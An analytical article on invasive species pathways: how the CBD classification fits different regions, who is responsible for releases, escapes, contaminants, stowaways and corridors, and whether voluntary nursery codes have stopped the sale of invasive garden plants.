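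South African records show that the categories don't suit every region equally well. Most of the country's introductions with a known pathway fall into only four subcategories, ten subcategories are empty, and 8% of introductions fit only under "other". Faulkner and colleagues suspect that this is because the drafters relied largely on European and global databases, which had few records from developing regions.

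South Africa's trade in traditional medicines is an important pathway, but it runs largely through informal markets. Nobody is likely to record whether a species arrived ready for use, escaped from a farm, or came from a population released for later harvest, so analysts cannot choose a subcategory. Even if they had that information, they would put most of these introductions under "other" and the farmed species under "horticulture", although rules written for commercial nurseries would probably not work in an informal market.

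The subcategories are also less useful for choosing controls than their detail suggests. The 2014 note listed pathway-specific international tools for only 14 of the 44 subcategories, and none for fur farms, contaminated bait or land vehicles.

The tests themselves partly explain the result. A broad category usually fits the available data and applies to many kinds of organism, so six large categories were always likely to do better than 44 small ones. But broad categories can still fail. The six used by New Zealand's biosecurity service, which are based on where officers can intercept arrivals, failed two of the tests because "mail" is a subset of "imports" and there is no category for species that spread over a land border. A global scheme needs that category, even though an island country does not.

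The finding that the six main categories are distinct seems generous. Wood packaging and the harlequin ladybird already fall between two of them, and specialists still apply the categories differently. *Primary and secondary invasion pathways*, a 2026 preprint by Canavan, Avery and colleagues, including Faulkner, assigns lantana seeds that road crews carry to the corridor category. Under the official decision key, those seeds should be stowaways or contaminants because people transported them by accident.

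Pumping untreated water between rivers and reservoirs is also hard to classify. It currently counts as a corridor, but *Understanding and classifying the raw water transfer invasion pathway* argues that the standard scheme represents it poorly. The corridor category describes natural spread, but a larva in a pipeline travels in water that a company supplies as a commodity, so it looks more like a contaminant.

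Faulkner and colleagues recommend having several people classify the same pathways before anyone adopts a new scheme, a test that the European project lacked. They base their own favourable view of the six categories instead on studies that had already used them for many regions, habitats and species groups.

### Local subcategories

Faulkner and colleagues considered refining the scheme, replacing it, or letting each country design its own. They favour a hybrid in which every country reports under the six main categories but may adapt or replace the subcategories to suit local management. South Africa could add the medicine trade and drop fur farming, which accounts for one known introduction there. European countries could keep the full list.

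Pergl and colleagues were more positive about the existing scheme, but they tested it on European species, and European databases had shaped the subcategories. Both assessments may be right, because the list could suit Europe fairly well and South Africa badly.

Some researchers have adapted the main categories. In *Alien species pathways to the Galapagos Islands, Ecuador*, Toral-Granda, Causton and colleagues (2017) merged release and escape into a single category, "intentional", when classifying 1,579 alien species recorded on the islands. They did this to keep a species' pathway separate from its current status, which can change.

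The islands' plants show why this is useful. People deliberately brought in 687 plant species for farms and gardens. Of all the alien plants on the islands, 534 could reproduce only with human help or grew only around settlements. Recording the pathway of a plant that has never left the garden as "escape" would be wrong today but might be right in ten years, even though nothing about its arrival would have changed.

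The merger loses little information because the researchers kept subcategories. Only four of the 724 intentional introductions were for biological control, wild fisheries or other use in nature, so a later analyst could still roughly separate releases from possible escapes. The changes to the unintentional categories are harder to reverse. The researchers widened "contaminant" to include organisms carried on things that are not commodities, and they created a stowaway subcategory for species that had come by boat or plane but might have been in the cargo. Another database would probably list some of the 99 species in that subcategory as contaminants.

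### Native or alien?

Gilroy, Avery and Lockwood (2016), in *Seeking International Agreement on What it Means To be "Native"*, would count a species as alien only if people had transported it directly, on purpose or by accident. A fish that swam through the Suez Canal would therefore be native in the Mediterranean.

In their 2017 reply, Hulme and colleagues wrote that the proposal would also make unaided arrivals native. They misread Gilroy and colleagues, who state that when an introduced population spreads, its descendants remain non-native. They cite the ruddy duck, an alien species that interbreeds with the endangered white-headed duck in Spain, and North American grey squirrels spreading from Italy. Both would still be non-native under the proposal, so the disagreement is about corridors.

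Gilroy and colleagues are mainly worried about climate change. Many species may survive only if they move to new areas, where being labelled non-native could expose them to eradication, while native status would usually protect them. Gilroy and colleagues also argue that "infrastructure" is too vague. Barred owls, which now harm the native spotted owl, spread into western North America because people planted trees and suppressed fires. Applying the corridor category to barred owls would mean deciding whether a planted wood is infrastructure.

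The argument about vagueness is fairly weak, because the 2014 note limits corridors to transport infrastructure, which does not include woods. The concern about climate change is reasonable, but a narrower rule would deal with it. The European Union's regulation on invasive species already exempts species that change their natural range without human intervention in response to climate change.

Hulme and colleagues call the proposal "unworkable" because many species arrive by several pathways. If a mussel's larvae drifted through a canal while adults travelled on ships' hulls, for example, the species would be both native and non-native. Gilroy and colleagues suggest presuming direct transport where a species occurs mainly around ports, airports or roads, but in a shipping canal both routes lead to much the same places. An analyst who gets the route wrong already puts the species in the wrong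 category, and under the proposal that mistake could also change the species' legal status.

They call it "unwise" because it would weaken prevention. Gilroy and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that governments can control harmful native species as pests. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has run an experimental programme to control barred owls, but it began only after the owls had started to harm spotted owls. Hulme and colleagues point out that people often learn that a species is a pest only after it has arrived.

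Hulme and colleagues also want anyone building major infrastructure to be required to show in advance that it will not cause invasions, and think that alien status would support this duty. This argument is not decisive, because a government could impose the duty through planning law without calling the fish alien. Overall, Hulme and colleagues are more convincing on canals, where somebody builds a specific route and could be made responsible for it, while Gilroy and colleagues have the better case on species that move because the climate is changing.

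### A scheme for all kinds of movement

The barred owl has no pathway in the current scheme. It did not spread along transport infrastructure, and the Convention on Biological Diversity reserves "unaided" for species that people had already introduced by another route. Faulkner, Hulme and Wilson (2024), in *Harder, better, faster, stronger*, extended the six categories to cover movements like this. They distinguish three broad types:

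- **Active dispersal by humans:** people carry the organisms, deliberately or by accident.
- **Human-mediated natural dispersal:** the organisms move without direct help, but as a result of human activities.
- **Natural dispersal:** the organisms move without human involvement.

These types divide into ten mechanisms, including intentional release, unintentional transport with commodities, movement along human-built corridors, and dispersal by natural forces such as wind or water. The barred owl's spread would count as human-mediated natural dispersal.

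The wider scheme also covers native species that conservationists want to move. It links each mechanism to actions that would promote or limit it and to the parties responsible, according to *new scheme to improve our understanding and management of dispersal*, a summary by C∙I∙B, the South African research centre where Faulkner trained. Governments need both kinds of action because they have promised to connect protected areas and to reduce introductions of invasive species. A strip of habitat that helps a threatened mammal reach a new reserve may also help an alien plant get there.

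A pathway scheme can classify how a species moved without settling whether it is native. Gilroy and Hulme could agree that a fish arrived through a canal and still disagree about its status. *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science* recommends classifying each population separately by dispersal mechanism, origin, status and impact, which would keep a dispute about one from changing the record of another.

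### Arrival and later spread

Faulkner expects the 2024 scheme to help with alien species spreading within a region they have already reached. Canavan and colleagues argue that this spread needs separate treatment. Like the European project, they distinguish primary from secondary pathways, but they let any biogeographical or jurisdictional boundary divide the two.

The Asian longhorned beetle's primary pathway to North America and Europe, for example, was wooden packing material from Asia. It then spread by secondary pathways, both by flying and in firewood, pallets and construction debris that people moved. These secondary pathways created separate infestations, which made the beetle harder to contain.

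The two stages need different controls, because rules on imported packing material don't stop beetles already in the country from spreading in firewood. Packing material arrives through a limited number of ports, where a national government can inspect it and apply international rules. Firewood travels on ordinary roads, often with people who don't know what is in it, and any response involves local authorities and landowners as well as the national government.

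Secondary pathways can also determine how fast a species spreads. In North America, the spongy moth advances about 2.5 km a year when its larvae drift on the wind, but the rate can exceed 20 km a year where people move its egg masses on vehicles, outdoor equipment and firewood. However, Canavan and colleagues say that researchers seldom know which secondary pathways contribute most, because they usually rely on indirect measures such as traffic or trade volumes.

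Canavan and colleagues accept that whether a movement counts as primary or secondary depends on which boundary is used. If someone takes a beetle-infested pallet from Italy to France, the beetles cross a national border but stay inside the European Union, so the movement is primary in a French database and secondary in a European one. They therefore describe the distinction as a practical aid for managers that will not suit every movement. It is most useful where the boundary separates different biosecurity systems, as it does around an island state such as Iceland.

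The label "secondary" alone is therefore of little use to anyone who combines databases. If a record instead gives where a journey began and ended, each user can apply the boundary that matters to them.

### The cost of changing a standard

Even an imperfect scheme is useful if everyone uses the same one. As Wilson and colleagues explain in their introduction to the special issue, people can adapt an informal framework as they go, but changing a standard requires formal documentation and, ideally, consultation with its users. It may also require reclassifying old records, as the European project had to do.

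Separating arrival from later spread would be easy, because it adds information without changing any category. Pergl and colleagues have already recorded primary and secondary pathways within the existing scheme. The 2024 scheme should also be fairly easy to combine with old data because it builds on the six categories, but databases of alien species will contain little about the native species it adds.

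The hybrid would preserve global totals for the six categories but make subcategories harder to compare between countries. If one country merged ballast water with hull fouling and another kept them apart, nobody could use their combined records to judge a ballast-water rule. Countries could reduce this problem by keeping the subcategories that correspond to international rules and changing only the rest. Some loss of comparability seems acceptable in exchange for subcategories that fit local trade, especially where the current ones are empty.

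Gilroy and colleagues' proposal would disrupt existing data the most. According to Hulme and colleagues, canals have brought in over 40% of Europe's alien marine species. Some of these also travelled by ship and would still count as alien, but many others would be reclassified as native. A government could then report fewer introductions under Target 6 even if just as many new species were arriving.

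## Who is responsible for each pathway, and which controls follow?

In 2008 Hulme and his co-authors named a responsible party for each of their six categories, for example the applicant for a release and whoever caused the earlier introduction for unaided spread. Escape is the most disputed category, because documents of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) are inconsistent about whether an escape is intentional. Whether it counts as intentional affects who needs a permit, who has to prove that a species is safe, and who pays if it gets out.

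### From two classes to a gradient

The 2008 scheme replaced the split between intentional and unintentional introductions with a gradient of human involvement. In a release, people choose the organism, carry it to the new region and put it into the wild. In an escape, they also choose and carry it, but intend to keep it contained. With a contaminant, they choose only the goods it arrives with, and with a stowaway, they only operate the ship or lorry that carries it. A corridor is a route that people built, such as a canal or tunnel, perhaps a century earlier. In unaided spread, people play no part at the time.

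Regulators have fewer controls available as pathways move from release towards unaided spread. Someone who plans a release can apply for permission first. A shipping company cannot apply for permission to carry larvae it doesn't know about, but it can treat its ballast water. When a parrot flies across a border, there is nobody to regulate, and the country it enters can only watch for it and respond.

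Intention also varies within a category. A flood may wash plants out of a garden pond into a river, a gardener may rinse a net in the river without noticing the fragments caught in it, or an owner who is tired of the plants may throw them into a stream. A court would probably treat the first as an accident, the second as carelessness and the third as deliberate, but all three are escapes because the owner brought the plants in for a pond.

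Essl and colleagues note that pathways can be divided by intention or by mechanism. Dividing the pond plants by intention would mean finding out what somebody was thinking, often years later and without knowing who it was. The reason for the import is usually easier to establish, and it is all that a division by mechanism requires. However, a court can't determine from the category "escape" whether anyone was at fault.

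### Responsible parties and instruments

The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2014 note follows the 2008 paper for most of the gradient. It assigns releases to the applicant, escapes mainly to the importer, and stowaways mainly to the carrier. For contaminants, it makes the exporter responsible for measures to show that the goods meet health standards, and the importing country responsible for inspecting them. For natural spread from a neighbouring region, including spread through corridors, it recommends monitoring and rapid response but names no responsible party. The 2008 paper named the developer for corridors and the polluter for unaided spread.

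The table follows the 2008 allocation and gives one instrument now in force for each category. An ISPM is an international standard for plant-health measures, issued under the International Plant Protection Convention.

| Category | Responsible party | Main control | Instrument in force | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Applicant | Permit after a risk assessment | ISPM 3, on biological control agents | Leaves out hunting, angling and landscaping |
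| Escape | Importer | Screening before import; containment | EU Regulation 1143/2014 | Restricts only listed species |
| Contaminant | Exporter | Inspection and certification | International Plant Protection Convention | Hidden or unfamiliar pests get through |
| Stowaway | Carrier | Cleaning or treating the vector | Ballast Water Management Convention | Leaves out hull fouling |
| Corridor | Developer | Assessment before building; monitoring | CBD, Article 14 | Gives states wide discretion |
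| Unaided | Whoever caused the earlier introduction | Monitoring; rapid response | CBD, Article 3 | Contains no procedure for claiming costs |

A permit has to come before a release because a release is hard to undo. People released cane toads in many countries to eat the insects in sugar cane. The toads spread rapidly, and their poison kills dogs, snakes and lizards, according to an information paper circulated by the Convention on Biological Diversity in 2018. Biological control now has an international standard, ISPM 3, which covers the export, import and release of control agents. In 2014 no comparable standard covered releases in general. A landowner who wants to stock an estate with foreign deer therefore deals mainly with national law, which may be strict or almost absent.

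An importer of captive organisms can satisfy a regulator by showing either that the species is unlikely to escape or that it would do no harm if it did. The European Union's regulation removes this choice for species of Union concern, which people may not freely import, keep, breed or sell. The list includes the North American signal crayfish and other crayfish that carry crayfish plague, a disease that has killed large numbers of Europe's native crayfish. Member states must destroy new arrivals of listed species and manage established populations. An unlisted species faces none of these restrictions, however likely it is to escape. The importer loses control of an animal once a shop has sold it, so prevention depends on pet shops and owners. For garden plants and zoos, it depends largely on voluntary codes.

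International rules are most developed for contaminants, because crop pests cost farmers money and disputes about them disrupt trade. Under World Trade Organization law, a plant-health measure that conforms to an International Standard for Phytosanitary Measures is presumed lawful. A country that wants stricter rules normally has to justify them with a pest risk analysis, which is difficult for an organism that nobody has studied.

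Even known pests get through. Between 2004 and 2011, 24% of the budwood cuttings imported into South Africa were contaminated, mostly with insects and mites that officials could find by examining the plants. Fungi and internal parasites are harder to detect because an infected plant or animal may show no symptoms at the border. Regulators can respond by banning the host, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service did in 2016 when it banned imports of 201 species of salamander because some carry a fungus that kills other salamanders. The ban shifts the burden from the exporter, who would have had to certify healthy animals, to the importer, who loses the trade. Bans can also come late. Myrtle rust, a fungal disease, was found on a nursery plant in Hawaii in 2005, but the first ban on importing plants of the myrtle family came in 2007.

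The main change for stowaways since the 2014 note is that the Ballast Water Management Convention, which the International Maritime Organization adopted in 2004, took effect in September 2017. Hull fouling is still a gap, because the organisation deals with it only through guidelines, first adopted in 2011. The wood packaging rules in ISPM 15 don't fit the allocation of responsibility to carriers. The CBD list treats beetles in a pallet as stowaways, but the plant-protection authorities of the exporting and importing countries must make sure that the wood has been treated and marked.

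"Carrier" can also mean a traveller. Visitors have taken seeds and soil into Antarctica on their clothes and in their luggage, so the Australian Antarctic Division requires its scientific projects to check personal belongings before travel. Biosecurity services have to persuade or inspect tourists individually, whereas a shipping line can train its crews and keep records.

In 2014 no international instrument dealt specifically with corridors. Article 14 of the Convention on Biological Diversity already required states to have procedures for assessing projects likely to do significant harm to biodiversity, but only "as far as possible and as appropriate". In 2022 the parties to the convention sent draft advice for peer review, as an annex to decision 15/27. It recommended considering invasive species when planning, building and running inland waterways, and setting up joint early-warning systems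 for channels between river basins. Such advice suits new canals better than old ones, because the company that dug an old canal may no longer exist and the present operator can reasonably say it did not choose the route.

Responsibility for unaided spread is the clearest in principle of any pathway, but also the hardest to enforce. Article 3 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, as restated in the Convention's 2002 decision, makes states responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. Hulme and colleagues extend this to inaction. They argue that a government that decides not to control an established alien species, such as the grey squirrels in Italy, should ensure that its decision does not harm neighbouring countries. But Article 3 gives those countries no procedure for recovering their costs.

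New Zealand's experience with myrtle rust shows why the receiving country needs its own defences. The disease was already widespread in eastern Australia, so New Zealand restricted imports of cut flowers and lengthened the quarantine of plants in the myrtle family to six months. The rust still appeared in May 2017, probably because strong winds had blown spores across the Tasman Sea, which neither an exporter nor a carrier could have prevented.

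Rapid response sometimes eradicates a new arrival. New Zealand found the Asian form of the spongy moth in 2003, probably after it had arrived with used cars from Japan, and declared it eradicated in 2005. It also eradicated the Queensland fruit fly after finding one in Auckland in 2015. In Tonga, six mongooses arrived in a container from Fiji in 2016. Two were dead on arrival and officials killed two more at once, but the other two got away, and trappers are believed to have caught only one of them. Earlier controls had missed the arrival in all three cases, so monitoring is useful for every pathway, not only for unaided spread.

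In November 2024, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted their most recent decision, which urges governments to develop or strengthen national laws on the movement of alien species. Voluntary guidance and codes may complement those laws, including for online trade. The decision also endorses guidance on cross-border e-commerce in live organisms. A private seller who mails a plant abroad may be both its exporter and its carrier, and may not realize it.

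### Is an escape intentional?

The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2014 note treats escape in three different ways. It calls escape unintentional, but applies Guiding Principle 10, which covers intentional introductions. Its final table then lists escape under both Principle 10 and Guiding Principle 11, which covers unintentional introductions.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2018 information paper classes both release and escape as intentional introductions. Invasive-species specialists from the International Union for Conservation of Nature wrote it, and according to its cover note, their views are not necessarily those of the treaty's Secretariat, so the paper does not settle whether escape counts as intentional.

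Separating the import from the animals' later escape removes much of the confusion. The treaty's definition of introduction covers movement into a cage, so a farmer who imports mink has made an intentional introduction before any animal gets out. The escape is usually an accident. Principle 10 fits the import and Principle 11 fits the escape, so the table that lists both is probably the best of the note's three answers.

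The first difference between the principles concerns permits. Under Principle 10, nobody should introduce a species to a country for the first time without prior authorisation from that country's authorities. The same applies to later introductions of a species that is already invasive there or could become so. The authority should carry out a risk analysis before it decides. Under Principle 11, states should have provisions for dealing with unintentional introductions, but each importer does not have to apply for authorisation.

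Suppose a dealer wants to sell a floating plant for garden ponds that is new to the country. If the authority applies Principle 10, the dealer has to apply and wait for a decision. If it applies only Principle 11, he can start selling the plant and has to stop only if the state makes a rule for the pond trade that covers it.

Principle 10 also changes the burden of proof. The dealer would normally have to show that the plant is safe, perhaps with records from countries with a similar climate, although the receiving state may assign the burden differently. Without the principle, the authority would probably have to show that the plant was dangerous enough to restrict. Most new ornamental plants have no record either way, so whether one is let in could depend on who has the burden of proof.

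Liability depends on the same choice, though less directly. The guiding principles would make the dealer pay for control only if he broke national law, and an authorisation under Principle 10 may carry conditions such as containment, monitoring or a plan for escapes. If his permit requires the pond to be above the flood line and he digs it beside the river, he has broken a condition. But a dealer who never needed a permit may have broken no law, in which case the public pays to clear the river.

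Principle 10 does not require authorisation for repeat imports of a species that nobody regards as potentially invasive, so a nursery can keep importing a plant it has sold for decades. The principles are also non-binding, so a government that wants the stricter reading has to put it into national law.

### Who pays for an escape?

Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes environmental damage pays to prevent it and clean it up. To apply this to an escape, an authority has to trace an organism in the wild to the person who kept it.

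To hold keepers responsible for escapes, a regulator would need a register of premises, so that it knew who held the species. This is practical for fur farms, zoos and fish farms, but much less so for aquariums in private homes. It would also need written containment standards to judge whether a keeper was at fault, and a way to trace escaped organisms. A vet can microchip a mink, but the mink's wild-born offspring will not have a chip. A genetic test can link an animal to a breeder whose stock is distinctive, but it is of little use for a garden plant if nurseries have sold identical cuttings to thousands of people.

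European law already requires something close to this for a small group of keepers. Under Regulation 1143/2014, an institution that wants to do research on a species of Union concern needs a permit. It must hold its specimens in containment, mark animals where appropriate, keep them under surveillance and have a contingency plan. If one of these animals turned up in a nearby wood, the authority would have a short list of places to ask, which it doesn't have for a popular aquarium fish.

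The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2018 paper attributes the arrival of the alga *Caulerpa taxifolia* in the Mediterranean to an accidental release from the Oceanographic Museum in Monaco in 1984. By 1992 the alga had reached Liguria in Italy, where it forms dense beds that exclude almost all other marine life. Fishing nets and trawls probably helped to spread it, so even with a known source, it would be hard to divide the cost of the damage in Italy between the museum and the owners of the fishing boats.

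Nobody knows what share of Florida's Burmese pythons descends from unwanted pets, so no court could fairly divide the costs among those responsible.

A legislature could impose strict liability, under which keepers pay whether or not they were at fault. Whether a flood carried the plants away or the owner threw them into the stream would then affect punishment but not who pays for removal. Strict liability would also give keepers a reason to prepare for storms. It would not help where the authority cannot find the keeper, or where the keeper cannot afford to pay, since eradicating a species can cost far more than a pet owner will ever have.

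Governments have applied the polluter-pays principle to invasions only to a limited extent. Article 21 of the EU regulation follows the principle in requiring member states to "aim to recover" the costs of dealing with invasive species, but this is weaker than a duty to charge those responsible. Hulme argued in *Invasion pathways at a crossroad* (2015) that reducing the problem would require polluter-pays legislation and better enforcement. Two years later, Hulme and colleagues described the principle as still to be developed. They saw a role for it even in unaided spread, where the polluter might be in another country.

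Authorities could also collect the money before anything escapes. Principle 10 allows them to require payment for assessment and management as a condition of approval. For example, a charge on every imported aquarium fish could pay for monitoring rivers and removing new populations, without anyone having to trace a fish to a particular tank. But careful and careless owners would pay the same, so the charge would do little to stop people emptying their tanks into a lake. It would probably work best alongside containment rules for large keepers, whom inspectors can visit.

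### Common rules for traded organisms

Hulme and his co-authors wrote in 2008 that releases and escapes should be fairly easy to monitor and regulate, but that governments had found the laws difficult to develop. They also thought that release, escape and contaminant introductions posed similar risks and would all benefit from standardised rules.

It makes sense to use one assessment of a species for both release and escape, because a water plant chokes a river in the same way whether someone planted it there or it floated out of a pond. Importers would also have less reason to describe a plant as ornamental to avoid the stricter procedure for releases. The level of containment could still affect the decision, since a locked laboratory prevents escape much better than a garden pond.

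The argument is weaker for contaminants. They arrive with traded goods, so customs and quarantine officers can check for them when they check the goods. But assessing individual species requires knowing which ones to assess, and an importer of potted palms may not know which insects, snails or fungi are in the soil. The rules therefore have to apply to the goods, for example by requiring growers to use clean soil or to keep their nurseries free of particular pests. A common standard could set the same acceptable level of risk for all three categories, but the exporter of the palms and the dealer in pond plants would have to meet it in different ways.

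## Do voluntary codes stop garden plants from escaping?

Voluntary codes have made some nurseries more aware of invasive plants, but there is little evidence that they have stopped nurseries from selling them. In Florida, slightly more dealers offered the plants on a voluntary "do not sell" list three years after the list was published than two years before. Legal bans also leave many invasive plants on sale. Codes and bans are both meant to keep invasive plants from reaching gardens, because the plants are very hard to contain afterwards.

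### How a garden plant gets out

Gardeners like plants that grow reliably in most conditions, resist pests and need little care. Hulme, Brundu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Integrating invasive species policies across ornamental horticulture supply-chains to prevent plant invasions* that the same traits help a plant survive without a gardener. Nurseries that choose plants to suit their customers therefore unintentionally choose plants that can live in the wild.

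People then plant them in large numbers and keep them for decades. Suppose a shrub grows in 10,000 gardens, and each garden has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of starting a wild population. Over 20 years, the chance for any one garden is 0.02%. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 does is about 86%, by the same formula as for repeated arrivals. These numbers are invented, but they show why each gardener has little reason to worry about a plant that is likely to escape from at least one garden.

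A garden plant's escape is easy to miss. Birds eat the berries, the wind takes the seeds, or someone tips garden waste over the back fence and a piece of root starts to grow. A mink farmer can notice that an animal is missing and perhaps catch it, but a gardener whose shrub spreads seeds every autumn still sees the shrub where it was planted. Breeders can produce sterile varieties, but Beaury, Patrick and Bradley (2021) note in *Invaders for sale* that some may not be fully sterile.

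Most garden plants never escape. According to Hulme and colleagues, the share that does is often less than 10%. But Great Britain and New Zealand each have roughly ten times as many plant species in cultivation as native species in the wild, so even a small share adds up to many species.

### Garden escapes in Europe

*Alien plants of Europe* (Arianoutsou, Bazos and colleagues, 2021) lists 6,250 alien species, subspecies and hybrids found growing wild in Europe by the end of 2019. Of these, 3,021 came from outside Europe, and the other 3,229 were native to one part of the continent and alien in another. The researchers assigned a primary pathway to 5,175 and found no relevant published information for the rest.

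Escape was the main category for both groups, and contaminant and release were also important. The top two subcategories were "ornamental" and "horticulture". These escape routes for garden plants overlap, so their combined lead is more reliable than which of them ranks first.

First records of plants from outside Europe rose steadily between 1951 and 2010, as did escapes from gardens and nurseries. Better recording probably explains part of the rise. The numbers fell after 2010, but Arianoutsou and colleagues attribute the fall to the delay between finding a plant and reporting it. The inventory leaves out plants that have grown only in cultivation, some of which may escape later.

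### What signatories promise

The Council of Europe's *Code of conduct on horticulture and invasive alien plants* (2011) was a joint project with the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO). It deals with the small percentage of deliberately introduced plants that escape cultivation and invade other habitats.

Belgium launched its own code in September 2011, through a public information programme called AlterIAS. Halford (2013), in *The Code of Conduct on Invasive Alien Plants in Belgium*, lists five commitments for nurseries, landscapers and other professionals:

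- keep informed about which plants are invasive in Belgium;
- stop selling or planting certain species;
- pass on information about invasive plants;
- promote non-invasive alternatives;
- help to detect new invaders early.

Gardeners and organisations can sign up too. Only the second commitment directly removes plants from sale. Under it, the trade agreed to stop selling 28 species, including Japanese knotweed and giant hogweed. Belgium had 64 invasive plants at the time, about 80% of them ornamentals, so the list left out more than 20 invasive ornamentals.

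In the United States, conservation groups, trade representatives and scientists drafted the St Louis Voluntary Codes of Conduct in 2001. There are separate codes for nurseries, governments, gardeners, landscape architects and botanic gardens. Under their code, nurseries should assess whether their plants are likely to become invasive, phase out those that experts identify as invasive, and encourage customers to choose other plants.

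Florida's growers' association went further by naming species. In 2001 it asked the trade to stop propagating, selling and using 34 plants, in addition to 11 it had announced in 1999, according to Lawn & Landscape's *FNGA Urges Florida Industry To Phase Out 34 Invasive Plants*.

### Awareness and sign-up

Only 7% of the nurseries interviewed for *Preventing horticultural introductions of invasive plants* (Burt, Muir and colleagues, 2007) had heard of the St Louis codes, four years after the codes were drafted. The researchers telephoned nurseries in the San Francisco Bay Area in March 2005 and interviewed 54 of them. All 54 knew the term "invasive species", and 82% agreed that their trade played a role in introducing invasive plants.

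On average, respondents said they had already taken 2.4 of the seven preventive measures that the survey drew from the codes. For example, 69% said they had encouraged customers to use non-invasive plants, and 39% said they had phased out plants that experts considered invasive. Nobody checked the nurseries' stock to confirm these reports. The codes cannot have caused most of this activity, because 93% of respondents didn't know the codes existed.

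Belgium's campaign reached many more people. AlterIAS surveyed 634 people in 2010 and 641 in 2013 and asked whether they had heard of the code of conduct on invasive plants.

| Group | Had heard of it, 2010 | Had heard of it, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurseries | 10% | 56% |
| Public green-space managers | 13% | 73% |
| Private green-space managers | 15% | 69% |
| Amateur gardeners | 7% | 24% |

The Belgian code did not exist in 2010, so the people who said yes that year were either thinking of another code or guessing. Some of the 2013 answers may be wrong for the same reason, but the increase is too large for such errors to explain much of it. Gardeners remained the least aware group, which matters because the general public buys most ornamental plants.

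After two years the code had 975 signatories: 481 horticulture professionals, 442 gardeners and 52 organisations. Halford estimates that roughly 10% to 30% of nursery professionals in trade federations had joined, along with 25% to 35% of municipalities. He concludes that the code reduced deliberate introductions, though only of certain species. The surveys and sign-up figures don't establish this, because they don't measure what nurseries sold, and a nursery that had never stocked giant hogweed could sign without changing anything.

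### Did the listed plants leave the shelves?

Caton (2005) tested this for the US Department of Agriculture in *Availability in Florida nurseries of invasive plants*. He checked a wholesale plant catalogue for the 45 species on the Florida list, comparing a 1999 edition with those from April to October 2004. He also searched for Florida dealers who sold the plants online in 2004, but had no earlier online figures for comparison.

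The catalogue offered 18 of the listed species in both years. The number of dealers selling them rose from 76 to 81, and the number of those dealers who belonged to the association that had issued the list rose from 26 to 47. Online dealers sold another eight species, so 26 of the 45 (58%) were still available in 2004.

The near-doubling among members is probably exaggerated. Caton identified members from the association's 2004–2005 directory, so a member that sold listed plants in 1999 and later closed or left the association would be counted as a non-member. This problem does not affect the total for all dealers, which hardly changed.

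The total was stable, but most of the dealers changed. Only 19 sold listed plants in both years; 57 of the 1999 sellers had stopped or left the catalogue, and 62 others had taken their place. Some of the 57 may have stopped because of the list, but customers could still buy the plants from other dealers.

The study has other limits. The association had announced the first 11 species in 1999, so the "before" catalogue may not be a clean baseline for them. The catalogue had about 1,100 advertisers, while the state had some 17,500 licensed nurseries and dealers. Caton counted dealers, not plants sold, and had no comparison group of unlisted plants. If the whole trade was growing, the list might have slowed sales of these species without reducing the number of sellers. The study is therefore good evidence that the list did not stop dealers from selling these species, but weaker evidence that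 it had no effect.

Beaury and colleagues later surveyed the plant trade across the lower 48 US states. Between 2017 and 2019 they searched Google and a database of nursery catalogues for 1,285 plants that governments or specialists had identified as invasive. They found 778 (61%) on sale, from 1,330 vendors. Many of the rest had first arrived by accident and may never have been sold. Among 434 species known to have been introduced deliberately through the trade, 83% were still available. Many invasive plants were therefore still easy to buy more than 15 years after the St Louis codes, although the study did not test any particular code.

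A later study by Beaury and colleagues examined 672 US nurseries that together sold 89 invasive species. According to Greenhouse Grower's *Are Nurseries at Fault for Spreading Invasive Species?*, these sales could help 25 of the species spread into areas that would become suitable for them with 2°C of warming.

### The arguments for self-regulation

The organisers of the St Louis codes argue in *Voluntary Codes of Conduct* that codes encourage initiative, help people exchange information and keep regulatory costs down. They present codes as a first step, to be used alongside "appropriate regulation".

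The strongest argument for voluntary codes is that they can provide information the trade lacks. In the Bay Area survey, 66% of respondents named lack of information as an obstacle, more than named staffing, time or money. A more recent interview study, *Ornamental horticulture in Southern Africa*, quotes a worker in the trade who had been given a thick book on invasive plants and nematodes and did not intend to read it. She wanted one page with pictures of Zimbabwe's ten worst invasive plants and the best things to plant instead. A code with a short list of species and alternatives could provide that.

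Codes may also be quicker to update than laws. The Dutch government and the plant trade agreed on a code on invasive water plants in 2010. By 2013 it had led to ecological assessments of three species newly on sale, according to EPPO's *Update on the Code of conduct on invasive alien aquatic plants* (2013). Wisconsin's legal list of invasive species took effect in 2009 and was last revised in 2015. The state's Department of Natural Resources began its current review in 2019. But quickly adding a species to a voluntary list helps only if dealers then stop selling it.

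Voluntary codes are less certain to save money. They spare the state some inspections and prosecutions, but someone still has to promote them. AlterIAS had a budget of just over €1 million, or about €1,000 per signatory, although the money also paid for general and school campaigns.

Individual firms also have little reason to pay to find out which plants are dangerous. If one importer pays for a risk assessment and the plant passes, competitors can sell it too. Hulme and colleagues compare New Zealand, where the industry pays for assessments, with Australia, where the government does. They report that New Zealand had approved fewer than 100 new plant species for cultivation since the late 1990s, while Australia had let in more than 1,500. The countries differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that importers bring in far fewer new plants when they have to pay for the assessments themselves,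 which a voluntary code does not force them to do.

### Free riders, profits and online sales

A nursery that stops selling a popular plant may lose customers to a competitor. Caton considers such free riding likely in a large, decentralised trade with no penalty for ignoring the list. The turnover among Florida's sellers fits this explanation, though dealers also join and leave a catalogue for other reasons.

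Nurseries do not describe free riding as a major obstacle. Only 11% of Burt and colleagues' respondents said other nurseries' inaction discouraged them, although 53% said they would be encouraged if others took part. People may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they sell invasive plants because their competitors do, so dealers' stock is probably better evidence than their answers.

Profit also affects which plants get onto a list. Florida's negotiators chose species partly because they had a small market share, which made the list easier to accept but reduced what it could achieve. *Are Non-Native Plants Perceived to Be More Risky?* surveyed Swiss horticulturists, and many said they were willing to take voluntary action, but their willingness depended on the benefits as well as the risks they saw in the plants. A code is therefore likely to work worst for popular plants, which may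 also escape most often because they grow in so many gardens.

Online trade weakens any local agreement. Even if a garden centre in Florida follows the list, its customers can order the listed plants online. In the national search, eBay offered 281 of the invasive species, more than any other vendor.

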